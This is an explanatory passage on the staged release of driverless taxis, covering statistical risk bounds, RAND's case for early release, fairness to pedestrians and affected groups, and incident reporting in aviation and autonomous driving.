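An assessor who starts with 90% confidence could let the fleet double its total mileage at each stage, from one million miles to two, then four, then eight. If no accident has occurred so far, the risk of one in the next stage is at most 2.6%. The overall risk isn't the sum of these limits, because each assumes a different worst-case taxi. At the start, the risk over the whole programme is at most 10%, the assessor's initial doubt.

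The limits become useful long before the fleet reaches 275 million miles. At the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about a 10% chance of at least one death in 10 million miles. After the taxis have driven 10 million miles without a death, the assessor can put their risk of one over the next 10 million at no more than 2.6%. This gives her a reason to permit a limited next stage, although she still can't show that the taxis' long-term death rate is lower than human drivers'.

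This reasoning does not help with the first stage, when the taxi has no record. The sceptic can suppose that an unsafe taxi would crash almost at once, so even a short trial carries a risk of up to 10%. A safety driver, low speeds and a verified braking monitor have to reduce that risk. The 90% confidence that the taxi is safe has to come from design reviews, proofs and tests. An assessor who starts at 50% gets much higher upper limits on the risk at every stage.

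The calculation applies only while the accident rate stays the same. If the developer retrains the detector or adds night driving, she needs a separate argument that the taxi is no worse than before, or n goes back to zero. Once the taxi has caused an accident, the belief that it practically never causes one cannot be maintained, and this version of the argument no longer supports continuing.

### Is it right to release a slightly better system early?

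Waiting for more evidence also leads to avoidable deaths if the new system is already safer than people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, because the cars start saving lives sooner and keep improving while in use. In some futures, the difference reached hundreds of thousands of lives.

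The direct benefit of a small early fleet is modest. If automated cars drove 1% of US miles and were 10% safer, they would save about 33 lives a year at the 2013 death toll. Most of the benefit RAND found comes later, from wider use, so the argument for early release depends on it bringing wider use sooner. Early release can also delay wider use. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the dragging crash in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

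A more basic difficulty is that nobody can know before release that a car will cause 10% fewer deaths. Distinguishing a 10% improvement from chance would take more than 20 billion miles of driving, over 70 times Waymo's driverless total by mid-2026. Around 300 million miles might be enough for injuries, which are far more common. A developer who releases a car because it is "10% better" is therefore relying on a forecast. If the car is 10% worse, the same small fleet would kill about 33 more people a year instead.

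Early release also puts pedestrians and road workers at risk, and unlike passengers, they haven't chosen to take that risk. Neither of the women hit in Tempe and San Francisco had agreed to take part in a trial. Supporters of early release can fairly reply that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with tired or drunk drivers either. If driverless taxis lower everyone's risk, keeping them off the road also imposes a risk that nobody agreed to.

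That reply is much weaker when the benefits and the risks fall on different people. Suppose driverless taxis save ten car passengers a year but kill two more wheelchair users than human drivers would have. Total deaths fall by eight, but wheelchair users would have good reason to object. A regulator can ask for results by group as well as in total, and delay expansion where one group does worse.

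Staged release makes the dispute much less acute because regulators no longer have to choose between full release and a ban. A short delay does little harm while the fleet is small, so a regulator can be strict about the first stages. As good evidence builds up, each year of delay leads to more deaths and caution becomes harder to defend. RAND's argument therefore supports expanding a system with a good record more strongly than putting an untested one on the road.

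### Incident reports and shared data

Each of these stages works only if people find out what went wrong. On 1 December 1974, a TWA aircraft approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early, hit a mountain and killed all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

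The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA, rather than the FAA, runs it and removes names from the reports. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This encourages them to describe mistakes that caused no harm and that nobody else would have noticed.

Reporting for driverless cars is narrower. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes, but not dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus. The order doesn't require companies to report their mileage either, so outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage.

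A company's report can also omit the most important fact. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA on the San Francisco crash did not mention that the taxi had dragged the woman. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report. An engineer at another company who read only those first reports would have had no reason to check how her own company's taxi behaves when a person is underneath it.

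Companies gain most from sharing information about hazards that any system could meet, such as an officer's unfamiliar hand signal. Suppose one such hazard occurs on average once every 5 million miles, and ten companies have each driven a million miles. Each company has about an 18% chance of having met it, but the chance that at least one of them has is about 86%. A fault in one company's software may not exist in the others', but the situation that exposed it is still worth testing on their systems.

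Companies have reasons not to share incident data. It can reveal how their software works, and a company that reports every near miss may look worse than one that reports few. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring every company to submit the same reports and mileage figures, and by penalising concealment more heavily than honest mistakes. Britain's 2024 Act gives inspectors the job of finding out why incidents happened, without assigning blame. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to have their leaders regularly review joint work on data sharing.
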